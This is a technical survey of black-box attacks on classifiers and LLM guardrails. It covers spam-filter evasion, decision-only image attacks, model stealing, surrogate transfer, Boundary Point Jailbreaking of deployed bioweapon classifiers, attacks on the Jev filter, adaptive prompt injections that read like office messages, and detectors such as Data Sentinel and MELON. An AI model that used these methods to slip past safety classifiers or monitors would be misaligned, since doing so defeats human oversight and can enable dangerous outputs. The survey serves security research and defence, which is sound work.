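The verdict has to change somewhere between step 0 and step 8. The spammer tests step 4 (allowed), step 6 (allowed) and step 7 (blocked), finding the boundary between steps 6 and 7 in three queries. This method, bisection, would take ten queries if the messages were 1,000 steps apart. Lowd and Meek's procedure tests the steps in order, which is simpler but can take as many queries as there are steps.

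The message at step 7 is only 2 above the threshold, so any word with a weight of −2 or lower will get it through. The spammer adds words from a list of 1,000, one at a time, which takes 1,000 queries. Suppose this finds "meeting", "Tuesday", "agenda" and "invoice" (−4), but misses "thanks", which is too weak to change the verdict.

With all four words added, the real spam has a total of −1 and gets through. The spammer then tries to use fewer added words. Without "invoice" the total is 3, which still passes, but removing any of the other three as well would get the message blocked. Replacing "Tuesday" and "agenda" with "invoice" also gives 3, so two added words are enough. No single word on the list is enough, since it would need a weight of −6. The attack takes fewer than 1,020 queries, nearly all of them used to test the word list.

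### Queries against real spam filters

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled. Each filter had almost 290,000 features and blocked 10% of legitimate mail. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the attack took a median of 25,000 queries against the naive Bayes filter and 10,000 against the maximum entropy filter. With a 23,000-word dictionary, it took 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the disguised messages used at most 17% more changes than the minimum needed, and none used more than 50% extra.

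These medians leave out runs in which the attacker never found two messages that differed by one word and fell on opposite sides of the boundary. That happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, partly because the attacker could change only the body of the email. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually avoid this problem by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

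The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to evade. At the same false positive rate, it missed 31% less spam. However, it gave some words very large weights, so an attacker who found those words could get spam past it with fewer changes.

In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied a spammer looking for a list of words that would help many messages get through. An attacker who could query the filter needed 30 words to get half of the blocked spam through, while one who could only guess at good words needed up to 150. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because spammers had padded so many messages with them that the filters had learned to treat them as suspicious. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining made the attack less effective.

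### Estimating a gradient from scores

The toy attack depends on each word having the same weight in every message. In a neural network, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input, so the attacker has to keep measuring. If the network returns a confidence score, they can estimate the score's gradient from differences between scores.

The simplest way is to change one pixel slightly, see how far the score moves, and repeat for every pixel. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that means about 150,000 queries for one gradient, and an attack takes many steps. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used random noise instead. They added a pattern of noise u to the whole image, subtracted the same pattern from another copy, and compared the two scores. For n patterns of size σ, the estimate is

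g = (1 / 2nσ) × Σᵢ [ s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

where s is the score the attacker wants to raise. Each difference shows how steeply the score rises in the direction uᵢ. Directions that raise it a lot get a large weight in the sum, directions that lower it count in reverse, and the result points roughly along the true gradient. The attacker can then run projected gradient descent, the usual white-box attack, with g in place of the real gradient.

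Ilyas and colleagues tested a query-only attack on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The attack had to make the network give a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They say the attack used 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than an earlier method that estimated the gradient pixel by pixel.

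One commercial filter, Clarifai's detector of explicit images, returned a probability for every query. Clarifai charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At the $2.40 rate, 11,550 queries would cost less than $30.

Attackers can also fool small text classifiers in few queries when they can see the classifiers' confidence scores. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose word replacements that lowered the confidence of BERT classifiers that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers' accuracy fell to about 2% within 20 queries per text. That count excludes the queries used to train the program on the same classifiers, so an attacker with only a few texts to disguise would need many more queries per text.

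### Attacking an image classifier with decisions alone

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that an attacker can fool a network even when the defender hides its scores. The paper's Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually makes it look like the original while the network still gets it wrong. Attacks usually start from the original image and look for a change that fools the network.

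At each step, the program moves the image slightly sideways, in a random direction that keeps it the same distance from the original. If the network still mislabels the image, the program moves it slightly towards the original and checks again. It keeps only the moves that leave the label wrong. If many more than half of the sideways moves fail, the steps are too large for the boundary between wrong and correct labels to be approximately flat across them, so the program shortens them. The attack ends when the program can't move the image any closer to the original.

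The Boundary Attack's final images were about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, it needed about 1.2 million queries per image, while the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack ran the network 16,000 times and computed as many gradients. Most of the Boundary Attack's queries made only small refinements, though, and the changes became almost invisible much earlier.

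The Boundary Attack never uses gradients, so defences that hide them have little effect on it. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks with defensive distillation. On handwritten digits, it found changes nearly as small as on an undefended network. On small colour photographs, the squared distance between the original and altered images roughly doubled but remained tiny.

Much of the expense comes from throwing away the failed moves, which also contain information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put them to use. Each round of their attack has three steps:

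1. Bisect the line between the current misclassified image and the original until the image lies almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Add small random changes to that image, record +1 for each that leaves the label wrong and −1 for each that restores the correct one, and average the changes with these signs. The average points roughly along the gradient, away from the correct label.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the new image is still misclassified, and start again.

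Step 2 uses the same idea as Ilyas and colleagues' estimate, but with a plus or minus sign in place of a difference in scores. It works only at the boundary, because further away nearly all the small changes would get the same answer and the average would be uninformative.

The table gives the typical change to each pixel value, in brightness levels out of 255, for the median of 100 photographs on ResNet-50. The figures are converted from the distances Chen and colleagues reported.

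| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The newer attack did better after 5,000 queries than the older one did after 20,000. Researchers have continued to reduce the number of queries needed, and *ADBA* (2024) reports a decision-only attack that significantly outperforms four leading ones on six image networks.

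### What hiding the score costs the attacker

A simple filter that returns its score can reveal all its parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models from commercial services using only their answers to queries. A logistic regression on d features turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. An attacker who sees the probability can recover the sum, which gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant term. After d + 1 queries, the attacker has enough equations to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, the researchers used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a handwritten-digit model they had trained themselves as a stand-in for someone else's. When the service returned only labels, they could still copy several types of model with more than 99% agreement, but needed up to 100 times as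 many queries.

Filters such as *Reflex-Guard* apply logistic regression to numbers that a small general-purpose model computes from the text. If that model is public, an attacker can compute the same numbers for any text. If the service also returned exact scores, the attacker could work out the filter's weights from n + 1 queries, where n is how many numbers the model produces for each text. The attacker would then have white-box access.

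For larger networks, hiding the score adds fewer queries to an attack than it used to, because attacks have improved. When Ilyas and colleagues limited their attack to the top label and its score, the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624. With only the label, it rose to 2.7 million, about 230 times the original figure. The attack then had to estimate how secure the wrong label was by adding noise to the image many times and counting how often the network still gave that label.

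Chen and colleagues needed far fewer queries a year later, though on a different network. When any wrong label would do, the largest change their attack made to any pixel was, in the median case, 5.7% of the pixel's range after 1,000 queries and 1.7% after 5,000. When the attack had to produce a particular label, the largest change was still 9.1% after 20,000 queries. An input filter has only two verdicts, so attacking one is more like the easier task, where any wrong label will do. Hiding an image filter's score therefore probably protects it less than Ilyas and colleagues' factor of 230 suggests, although it does rule out the quickest attacks.

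### Why text with a one-bit answer is harder

Decision-only attacks on images work because an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts. The attacker can always find an image at the decision boundary, where the smallest change may flip the verdict, and so learns from each answer.

An attacker with a forbidden request starts far from the filter's decision boundary, where nearly every rewording is blocked, whether it lowers the score or raises it. If one random edit in a million gets through, each answer gives the attacker only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when blocking and allowing are equally likely. Until an edit gets through, the search is little better than guessing.

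The attacker also can't easily approach the boundary from the other side, as the Boundary Attack does. Any blend of two images is still an image, but a text halfway between a harmless question and a forbidden one may mean nothing, and the protected model has to understand the final version. The toy spammer found a barely blocked message and could use it to test words because "invoice" had the same weight in every message. With a neural filter, a word that helps in one text may do nothing in another.

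For several years, this made decision-only access an obstacle. Attack programs for language models mostly relied on gradients, scores or written feedback from the target, and the successful attacks on the best deployed filters came from people or started from text people had written.

### A decision-only attack on two deployed classifiers

In February 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated attack that needs only one bit of information per query (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). They tested it on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both systems block requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An earlier version of Anthropic's system had largely withstood long tests by human attackers.

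The researchers scored the protected model's answers by how many specific technical details from a rubric they contained. Without the attack, both systems kept the score at zero.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | About 660,000 | About 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

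With some basic further prompting, the average for Anthropic's system rose to 68%, and the best score to 80.4%. These averages count only questions that got a non-empty reply, so they somewhat overstate how often an attacker would get a useful answer. The attacks were also universal, meaning that the researchers developed each one on a small number of questions and it worked on others that the search had not used. An attacker would therefore need to make the 660,000 queries only once.

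Broadly, the method makes up for the missing signal by measuring progress on inputs near the filter's decision boundary. Lowd and Meek's spammer did much the same with a barely blocked message. A neural filter has no fixed weights for words, so improvements found this way might not have carried over to a plainly harmful request, but in practice they did.

The number of queries needed still depended on the filter's quality. The same attack on a single question took about 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a simple classifier, made by prompting a small general-purpose model, and more than 20 times as many against the deployed systems. Random guessing failed even against the simple classifier.

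Two conditions made the attack easier than it would be for an outsider. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been closed after repeated blocked requests. They also used a separate jailbreak, which a person had found, to stop the protected model itself from refusing, though such jailbreaks are much easier to find than ways past the classifiers. The $330 covers only the queries. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for a wider audience, the attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI withheld some of the details.

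An attacker who has such a program and can keep querying can therefore get past a very good filter by watching only what it blocks. Davies and colleagues did not test classifiers whose answers vary a lot between attempts, and that variation might make the search harder.

### A fast filter also answers the attacker quickly

Operators choose small filters partly because they are fast and cheap, but this can also help an attacker who needs to make many queries. One example is Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026 and that developers already use to screen what agents read and do. A developer gives Jev the content to judge and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an agent's actions are safe. Jev returns a probability for each answer in about 0.3 seconds, at four cents per million input tokens.

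In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) first tried static attacks. They inserted common prompt injections into emails and asked Jev a question about each email. No injection changed a correct answer in 10,240 tests, so a benchmark of known attacks would have given Jev a perfect score.

The next test was an adaptive attack with score access. A program added a short text to the end of the content, altered a few words at a time and used Jev's probabilities to decide which changes to keep. The added text could not mention the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same. On emails, 11 of 28 searches reversed a confident, correct answer. On nine other sets of documents, the attack succeeded on 58 of 180 targets, or 32%, with up to 2,000 queries for each. A 2,000-query search on an email took about two minutes and cost about ten cents. Most successes came after the first 1,000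 queries, and the success rate was still rising at the 2,000-query limit, so an attacker who made more queries would do better.

Jev's probabilities vary slightly when someone repeats the same query. This noise didn't stop the search, because the program checked each promising result three more times.

Liu and colleagues also searched for universal attacks, scoring each candidate text on ten documents at once. Adding one text per dataset reversed the answers on 114 of 264 documents (43%) not used in the search, while a neutral note reversed none. Each search could take up to 50,000 queries, or about 50 minutes at the speed above, but the attacker then needs no queries for a new document. In the best case, the text found on one dataset also reversed at least 90% of answers on five others with different questions. The average over all pairs of datasets was 18%.

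Most of these questions were about topics, such as whether a news story was about sport. Jev was harder to fool when it had to judge whether an agent's recorded actions were safe, which is closer to a filter's job. Searches aimed at a single record got 4 of 40 unsafe records accepted. A universal text got 9 of 30 unsafe records accepted in one benchmark, but only about 1 in 30 in the other.

An operator who builds a filter on Jev can hide the probabilities from users and show only whether the filter blocked something. But TypeSafe sells access to the same model, so an attacker can ask it similar questions directly and read the probabilities without sending any test queries to the operator's filter. The attacker may not need to guess the operator's exact question, since some of the universal texts worked across questions.

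## Do attacks built on another model carry over to the filter?

An attacker who can't see a filter's weights can build the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the filter. Most of the search then takes place on the attacker's own computer, where gradients are available and the filter's operator can't see the attempts. The surrogate can be a public model or one the attacker trains on the filter's answers.

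### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained surrogates for image classifiers with decision-only access and very little data. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each image.
3. Train the surrogate on the images and the target's labels.
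4. Make a new image from each old one by computing x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)), where F_y is the surrogate's output for the label y that the target gave, and λ is a small step. Return to step 2 with the larger set.

Step 4 doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400, and each image takes one query. The new images lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where it matters most whether the target gives the same output. A surrogate trained on images chosen with random noise failed to learn.

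The researchers tested the method on three companies' services that automatically trained classifiers on customers' data. They uploaded the MNIST digits and attacked the resulting models without seeing their weights. The network from one company, MetaMind, labelled 95% of ordinary digits correctly. A surrogate that started from 150 MNIST images, none of which MetaMind had trained on, was 81% accurate. The researchers used it to alter 10,000 digits with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by up to 30% of its range, and MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of them. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was only 67% accurate, but its attacks still worked 78.72% of the time.

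Attacks built on a logistic regression surrogate, trained with 800 queries, succeeded 96.19% of the time against Amazon's model and 88.94% against Google's. Amazon's model was an easy target because it was itself a logistic regression. The Boundary Attack used about a million queries per image, whereas these 800 queries were enough to attack all 10,000 images. However, the images were simple digits, and the changes were large enough to see. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the surrogate method to any type of classifier.

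Hiding the target's gradients didn't stop the attack. Defensive distillation had no effect because the attacker's surrogate was not distilled and had usable gradients. Adversarial training worked only when it covered changes as large as the attacker's. A network trained against changes of 15% of the pixel range misclassified 38.54% of the images crafted on the surrogate with changes of 30%. A direct white-box attack of the same size succeeded only 10.12% of the time, a sign that the network's own gradients were misleading. Training against changes of 30% cut the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.31%, in a test that used only a one-step attack.

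### Any error or a chosen error

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether attacks transfer between larger networks, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They used five public networks and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They altered the photographs to make each network give either any wrong label or a particular wrong one, then tried the altered photographs on the other networks. They also built attacks on four networks at once and tried them on the fifth.

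| Attack built on | Attacker's goal | Success on a network not used in the attack | Typical change per pixel, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Any wrong label | 61–95% | 23 |
| One network | A chosen label | 0–4% | 23 |
| Four networks | Any wrong label | 94–100% | 17 |
| Four networks | A chosen label | 11–46% | 30 |

Changes of less than 2 levels per pixel were enough to fool the network the attacks were built on, but attacks that small transferred poorly, even when any error counted as success.

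Liu and colleagues also sent altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial service whose networks, training data and labels they knew nothing about. They altered the photographs without querying Clarifai. For one set, they used four other networks and tried to get a chosen label for each photograph. Judging by eye, they found that 76% of this set received labels unrelated to the photographs' real content, but only 18% received labels close to the chosen one.

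### Why attacks transfer

One explanation for this transfer is that models trained on the same data learn much the same function. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge tests fit this, since their attacks transferred between detectors trained on different halves of one dataset. But the trackpad digits and the Clarifai test show that data of the same kind can be enough, even when the attacker doesn't have the target's own data.

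Attacks may also transfer because different models rely on the same features. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of their surrogates' gradients with those of a target network, pixel by pixel. The signs agreed far more often than they would by chance, mainly on the pixels that distinguish one digit from another. Surrogates whose attacks transferred less well agreed with the target on fewer pixels.

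For large photographs, Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients for the same image were almost at right angles to each other, but that their decision boundaries were in similar places. When they moved a photograph of an anemone fish along one network's gradient, all five networks soon began to mislabel it at about the same point. Further from the original, the networks gave the image different labels. That would explain why attacks that aim for any wrong label transfer so much better than attacks that aim for a particular one.

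These explanations are compatible, because similar data can lead models to rely on similar features and so draw similar boundaries. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) adds that an attack transfers only if it works through something the models share. Attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks that directly manipulate one model's internal representations fail on another.

Some attacks built on one text filter are likely to work on another, because developers train these filters on similar collections of jailbreaks and injections and often start from the same few base models.

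### What has to transfer when a filter guards a language model

Since a filter has only two verdicts, evading one resembles the easy case on images, where any error will do.

Getting the protected model to misbehave is closer to forcing a chosen label than evading the filter is, because only a few of the model's countless possible replies help the attacker. If an attack leaves the request readable and the protected model would comply with it, only the evasion of the filter has to transfer. If the protected model would refuse, the attacker also needs a way past its training.

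The first results on language models suggested that even this harder kind of transfer was easy. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used gradients to find suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) that made two open Vicuna models comply with harmful requests. The same suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 for 87.9% of requests, on PaLM-2 for 66%, on GPT-4 for 53.6% and on Claude 2 for 2.1%. Vicuna's developers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why OpenAI's models were so much more vulnerable than Anthropic's.

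*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested suffixes of this kind on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. For three models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers (versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling), the average increase in the share of harmful replies was zero. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Models that learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to attack.

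Some of these attacks failed because they were weak even on the model they were built on. Suffixes built on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was little effect to carry over. Meade and colleagues say that suffixes that transfer to such models may exist, but that the search program doesn't find them reliably. AI agents have since written much better search programs, as *Claudini* showed.

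A search can also overfit to its source. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested suffixes on requests other than the ones they were built for. Suffixes the search program had rated as failures worked on 71.3% of the other requests, while those it had rated more successful worked on 46.3%. This was transfer between requests, not between models, but overfitting could limit both.

More recent protected models have been hard to attack through surrogate models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested prompt injections against agents that handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team messages. Injections built using gradients succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but injections built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. A program that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded in only about 5% of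 attempts. Given four attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 30% of tasks.

### Transfer to text filters

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an open filter helps an attacker evade a commercial one, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, which returns a verdict but no score. The researchers ran eight standard programs that disguise a text by changing its most influential words. Such programs have difficulty identifying those words without scores, so the researchers let them rank the words with Protect AI v2, an open filter with 184 million parameters, and then try the changes on Azure.

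The open filter helped the attacks a little. Averaged over the eight programs, it raised the share of injections that got past Azure from 64% to 70%, and the share of jailbreaks from 13.0% to 14.6%. There were only 78 jailbreaks, so even the biggest improvement, from 15.4% to 19.2%, was three more prompts. Azure had also missed 41% of the injections and 10% of the jailbreaks before anyone altered them, so the attacks account for only part of these rates.

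Disguises that change a text's characters in fixed ways need no surrogate model, and on average they got 60% of the jailbreaks past Azure's filter. Hackett and colleagues suggest that filters miss these disguises because they were trained on different data from the model they protect, and that model may still understand the text. The researchers checked that altered prompts still worked, but say this needs more rigorous measurement.

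*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026; first version October 2025) reports a much higher figure. They attacked language models that write several answers and choose the best. The prompts were built on Llama 3.1 8B without using a filter in the search, yet they got past four filters (two versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's moderation services) about 82% of the time on average. This shows that an attack on a language model can get past a filter as a side effect, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the original requests the same filters would have missed.

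The same study supports distinguishing between fooling a filter and controlling the model it protects. Prompts that succeeded on the open models worked on OpenAI's o3-mini at most 34% of the time, though some other commercial models were more vulnerable. Prompts built on Llama 3.1 8B, which was relatively hard to attack, transferred better than prompts built on easier models. Nahin and colleagues think this is because a more resistant model forces the search to find stronger prompts.

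### Copying a guardrail through its interface

If no public model resembles the filter closely enough, an attacker can try to train a copy, as Papernot and colleagues did with images. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*. They started with 3,600 jailbreak prompts in one experiment and 4,200 prompts from a prompt-injection dataset in another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer these prompts as the commercial system would, using the system's ratings of its answers as a reward. Their program then generated more prompts like those on which the copy and the original differed most. The queries cost less than $85.

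Yao and colleagues report that the copies matched more than 92% of the originals' rules, as measured by a multiple-choice quiz on ethical values. The quiz is weak evidence of whether a copy would block the same inputs. On jailbreaks, the copies were much less safe than the originals. Llama Guard gave ChatGPT's replies an average harmfulness score of 0.025 and its copy's replies 0.201. For Qwen3 and its copy, the scores were 0.054 and 0.294.

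The copies also imitate the whole system, since an outsider can't easily tell whether the filter or the protected model refused a request. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies what share of refusals is due to a guardrail, and that share varies as widely as the title suggests. Two of the filters in that study were text-only and never received a request's images, so any refusal prompted by an image had to come from somewhere else.

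An imperfect copy could still be useful, as the 67%-accurate digit surrogate was. Yao and colleagues showed that an attacker can cheaply imitate a guardrail's behaviour, but they did not test whether attacks built on their copies also evade the originals.

### What public weights and base models give an attacker

If an operator uses a published filter unchanged, an attacker can build the attack on a copy of that filter, so it doesn't have to transfer from another model. An attacker who doesn't know the operator's threshold can keep searching until the input's score is far below any threshold the operator is likely to use. The search requires no queries to the operator's service, so the operator can't notice it.

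If a defender fine-tunes a published filter before using it, the attacker's copy matches it less closely. The limited-knowledge tests on images suggest that this would help the defender very little. There is less evidence on text. Attacks that failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2 show that a common origin doesn't guarantee transfer, but those models were trained separately and probably have less in common than a filter and its fine-tuned version.

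Building a new filter from a public base model reveals less to an attacker. The attacker still knows how the filter divides text into tokens and what its weights were before training, and can train a surrogate from the same starting point on public collections of attacks. But filters with closely related bases can behave very differently. Protect AI v2 is built on a model called DeBERTa, and Meta's first Prompt Guard on a multilingual version of it. When Hackett and colleagues used each filter's own scores to guide the word changes, Protect AI v2 missed 68% of injections, up from 16% before the changes, while Prompt Guard missed less than 3%. They tested the filters only on attacks, so Prompt Guard may have done well partly by blocking too many harmless inputs as well. Meta's own figures suggest this, since the filter caught few attacks when set to block only 1% of harmless inputs.

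Publishing the intermediate versions that developers save during training could be a more serious mistake. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested this on a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist prompt injection. An attack that worked through the saved versions in turn found a universal suffix that succeeded on the first try for 75.3% of test prompts. A standard search on the finished model, with the same amount of computation, succeeded on none. The test used a protected model, not a filter, but filters go through the same kind of training. If an operator starts from a public base model, the attacker already has the first version in the series.

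A filter built on a commercial model carries a similar risk if anyone can buy access to that model. In *FlipJev*, Liu and colleagues found texts that changed Jev's answers on one task and also on other tasks.

Keeping the weights private makes an attack less certain to work, but unreliable transfer protects a filter less than the success rates suggest. If only one in ten attacks built on a surrogate gets past the real filter, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 has a 90% chance that at least one will work. If that attack is universal, the attacker can reuse it. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a filter that resists one attack of a given type may well resist the rest. The attacker still needs only a few queries to find out whether any attack works, compared with the hundreds of thousands that Davies and colleagues needed without a surrogate.

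## How did published guardrails fare once attackers adapted to them?

By 2025, researchers had published many guardrails for language models, but most had tested them only on fixed lists of old attacks or with weak search programs. In October of that year, Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked 12 of these guardrails with methods adapted to each one. Most of the guardrails' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues' paper, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, reports rates above 90% against most of the 12 guardrails.

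### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Four of the 12 defences were filters. Three changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text, and three retrained the protected model to resist attacks. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, relied on information their developers assumed an attacker would not have.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. They consider gradient attacks on text brittle and used them against only one defence. Against four defences, they trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it for getting closer to success, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. Against the other eight, including all the filters, they used a search program and more than 500 human attackers, who competed for $20,000 in prizes. In the search program, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts after seeing their results, with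 up to 800 queries per target.

The researchers tested the filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks with simulated tools while one of the texts it reads contains a prompt injection. They used 80 scenarios from the benchmark's team-messaging, travel and office sets. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

### The results for the four filters

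Protect AI's filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are small BERT-type detectors. The fourth filter, Model Armor, is a commercial Google service. The search program had access to scores and the agent's response. The table shows the results when the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a static attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries, when the search succeeded |
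|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

With 80 scenarios, each success rate could be off by up to about ten points, so PIGuard's lead is probably real, but the differences among the other three filters mean little. PIGuard, formerly called InjecGuard, was designed to reduce over-defence. Mozilla AI ranked it first among the guard models it tested, according to Miller's *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*. AgentDojo's standard injection never succeeded against PIGuard, but the adaptive search did in most scenarios, usually within 50 queries.

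Llama Prompt Guard 2 hardly reduced even the static attack's success rate. It did much better in Meta's own AgentDojo test. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article on the filter's release, reports that 3.3% of attacks succeeded with this filter and 13.7% with Protect AI's. The two tests may have used different protected models, injections or thresholds, any of which could explain why Llama Prompt Guard 2 did better in Meta's.

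With GPT-5 Mini as the protected model, the standard injection never worked, even without a filter. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter, 75% with Llama Prompt Guard 2, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. It succeeded in 81% with Protect AI's detector, but that rate covers a slightly different set of scenarios, so it doesn't mean that the detector helped the attacker. Nasr and colleagues excluded the scenarios in which this detector mistook the secret that the attacker wanted to steal for an attack and removed it.

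### The cost in false alarms

Two of the filters also made the agent much less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a filter but only 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues reported this loss instead of a false positive rate, but Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, had measured false positives for both filters on harmless texts. Protect AI's detector blocked 13.8% of them, and the first version of PIGuard blocked 14.3%.

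An agent reads several texts during a task, so these errors add up. If each text has a 14% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, an agent that reads four texts has a 45% chance of at least one. Gemini lost close to that share of its successful tasks.

PIGuard's advantage over Protect AI's detector doesn't come from blocking more. The agent completed equally many tasks with either filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more with PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini. But part of PIGuard's advantage over Llama Prompt Guard 2 may come from over-blocking, since Llama Prompt Guard 2 lowered the agent's task completion by only two points. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep the little robustness they showed if operators tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate.

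### Why the filters missed these injections

Many of the successful injections read like ordinary workplace messages, such as a reminder or a note about company procedure. They presented the attacker's goal as one more step in the job instead of telling the agent to disobey its user.

Whether such a message is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether the user would want the agent to act on it, but a filter receives only the text. If an attacker and a real manager write the same sentence, the filter gives both the same score, so any threshold that blocks the attacker's message also blocks the manager's.

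An injection can get past the filter and still work on the protected model more easily than a jailbreak can. Disguising a forbidden request often makes the protected model's answer worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found on science questions. An injection in plain office language avoids this problem because the same wording looks harmless to the filter and reasonable to the agent.

Training adds to the problem, because a filter trained on a large collection of known attacks, as Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 was, can learn to detect words that are common in attacks. Li and Liu tested for this with 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three words typical of injections. Protect AI's detector flagged 43% of them. When a programmer asked whether it was safe to ignore a warning, the detector's attention was almost entirely on the word "ignore". An attacker who avoids such words leaves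 this kind of filter much less evidence of an attack.

Li and Liu reduced this bias in their own filter, PIGuard. They tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged, although no single token can be an attack. Then they had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. The retrained filter wrongly flagged 13% of the 339 test sentences, down from 36%, and caught slightly more attacks. This may be one reason PIGuard held up better than the other filters. But retraining cannot help a filter distinguish an injection from a genuine message with the same wording.

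### Two defences that relied on a secret

Data Sentinel tries to detect injections by their effect on a model. It tells a separate detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text under inspection. If the detector fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the system flags the text. The developers trained the detector against simulated attackers and reported that it missed almost no injections, including some adapted to it.

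Nasr and colleagues tested Data Sentinel on a benchmark in which the attacker tries to switch the protected model from one simple task to another, such as from judging sentiment to detecting spam. The language model they had trained to write attacks got past the detector in every case. The protected model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful attacks redefined the original task instead of openly replacing it, and Data Sentinel did not detect this as a change of goal.

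MELON runs the agent twice on the same outside text, first with the user's real request and then with a harmless dummy request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text must have caused it, so MELON flags the text. Its developers assumed the attacker would not know the dummy request.

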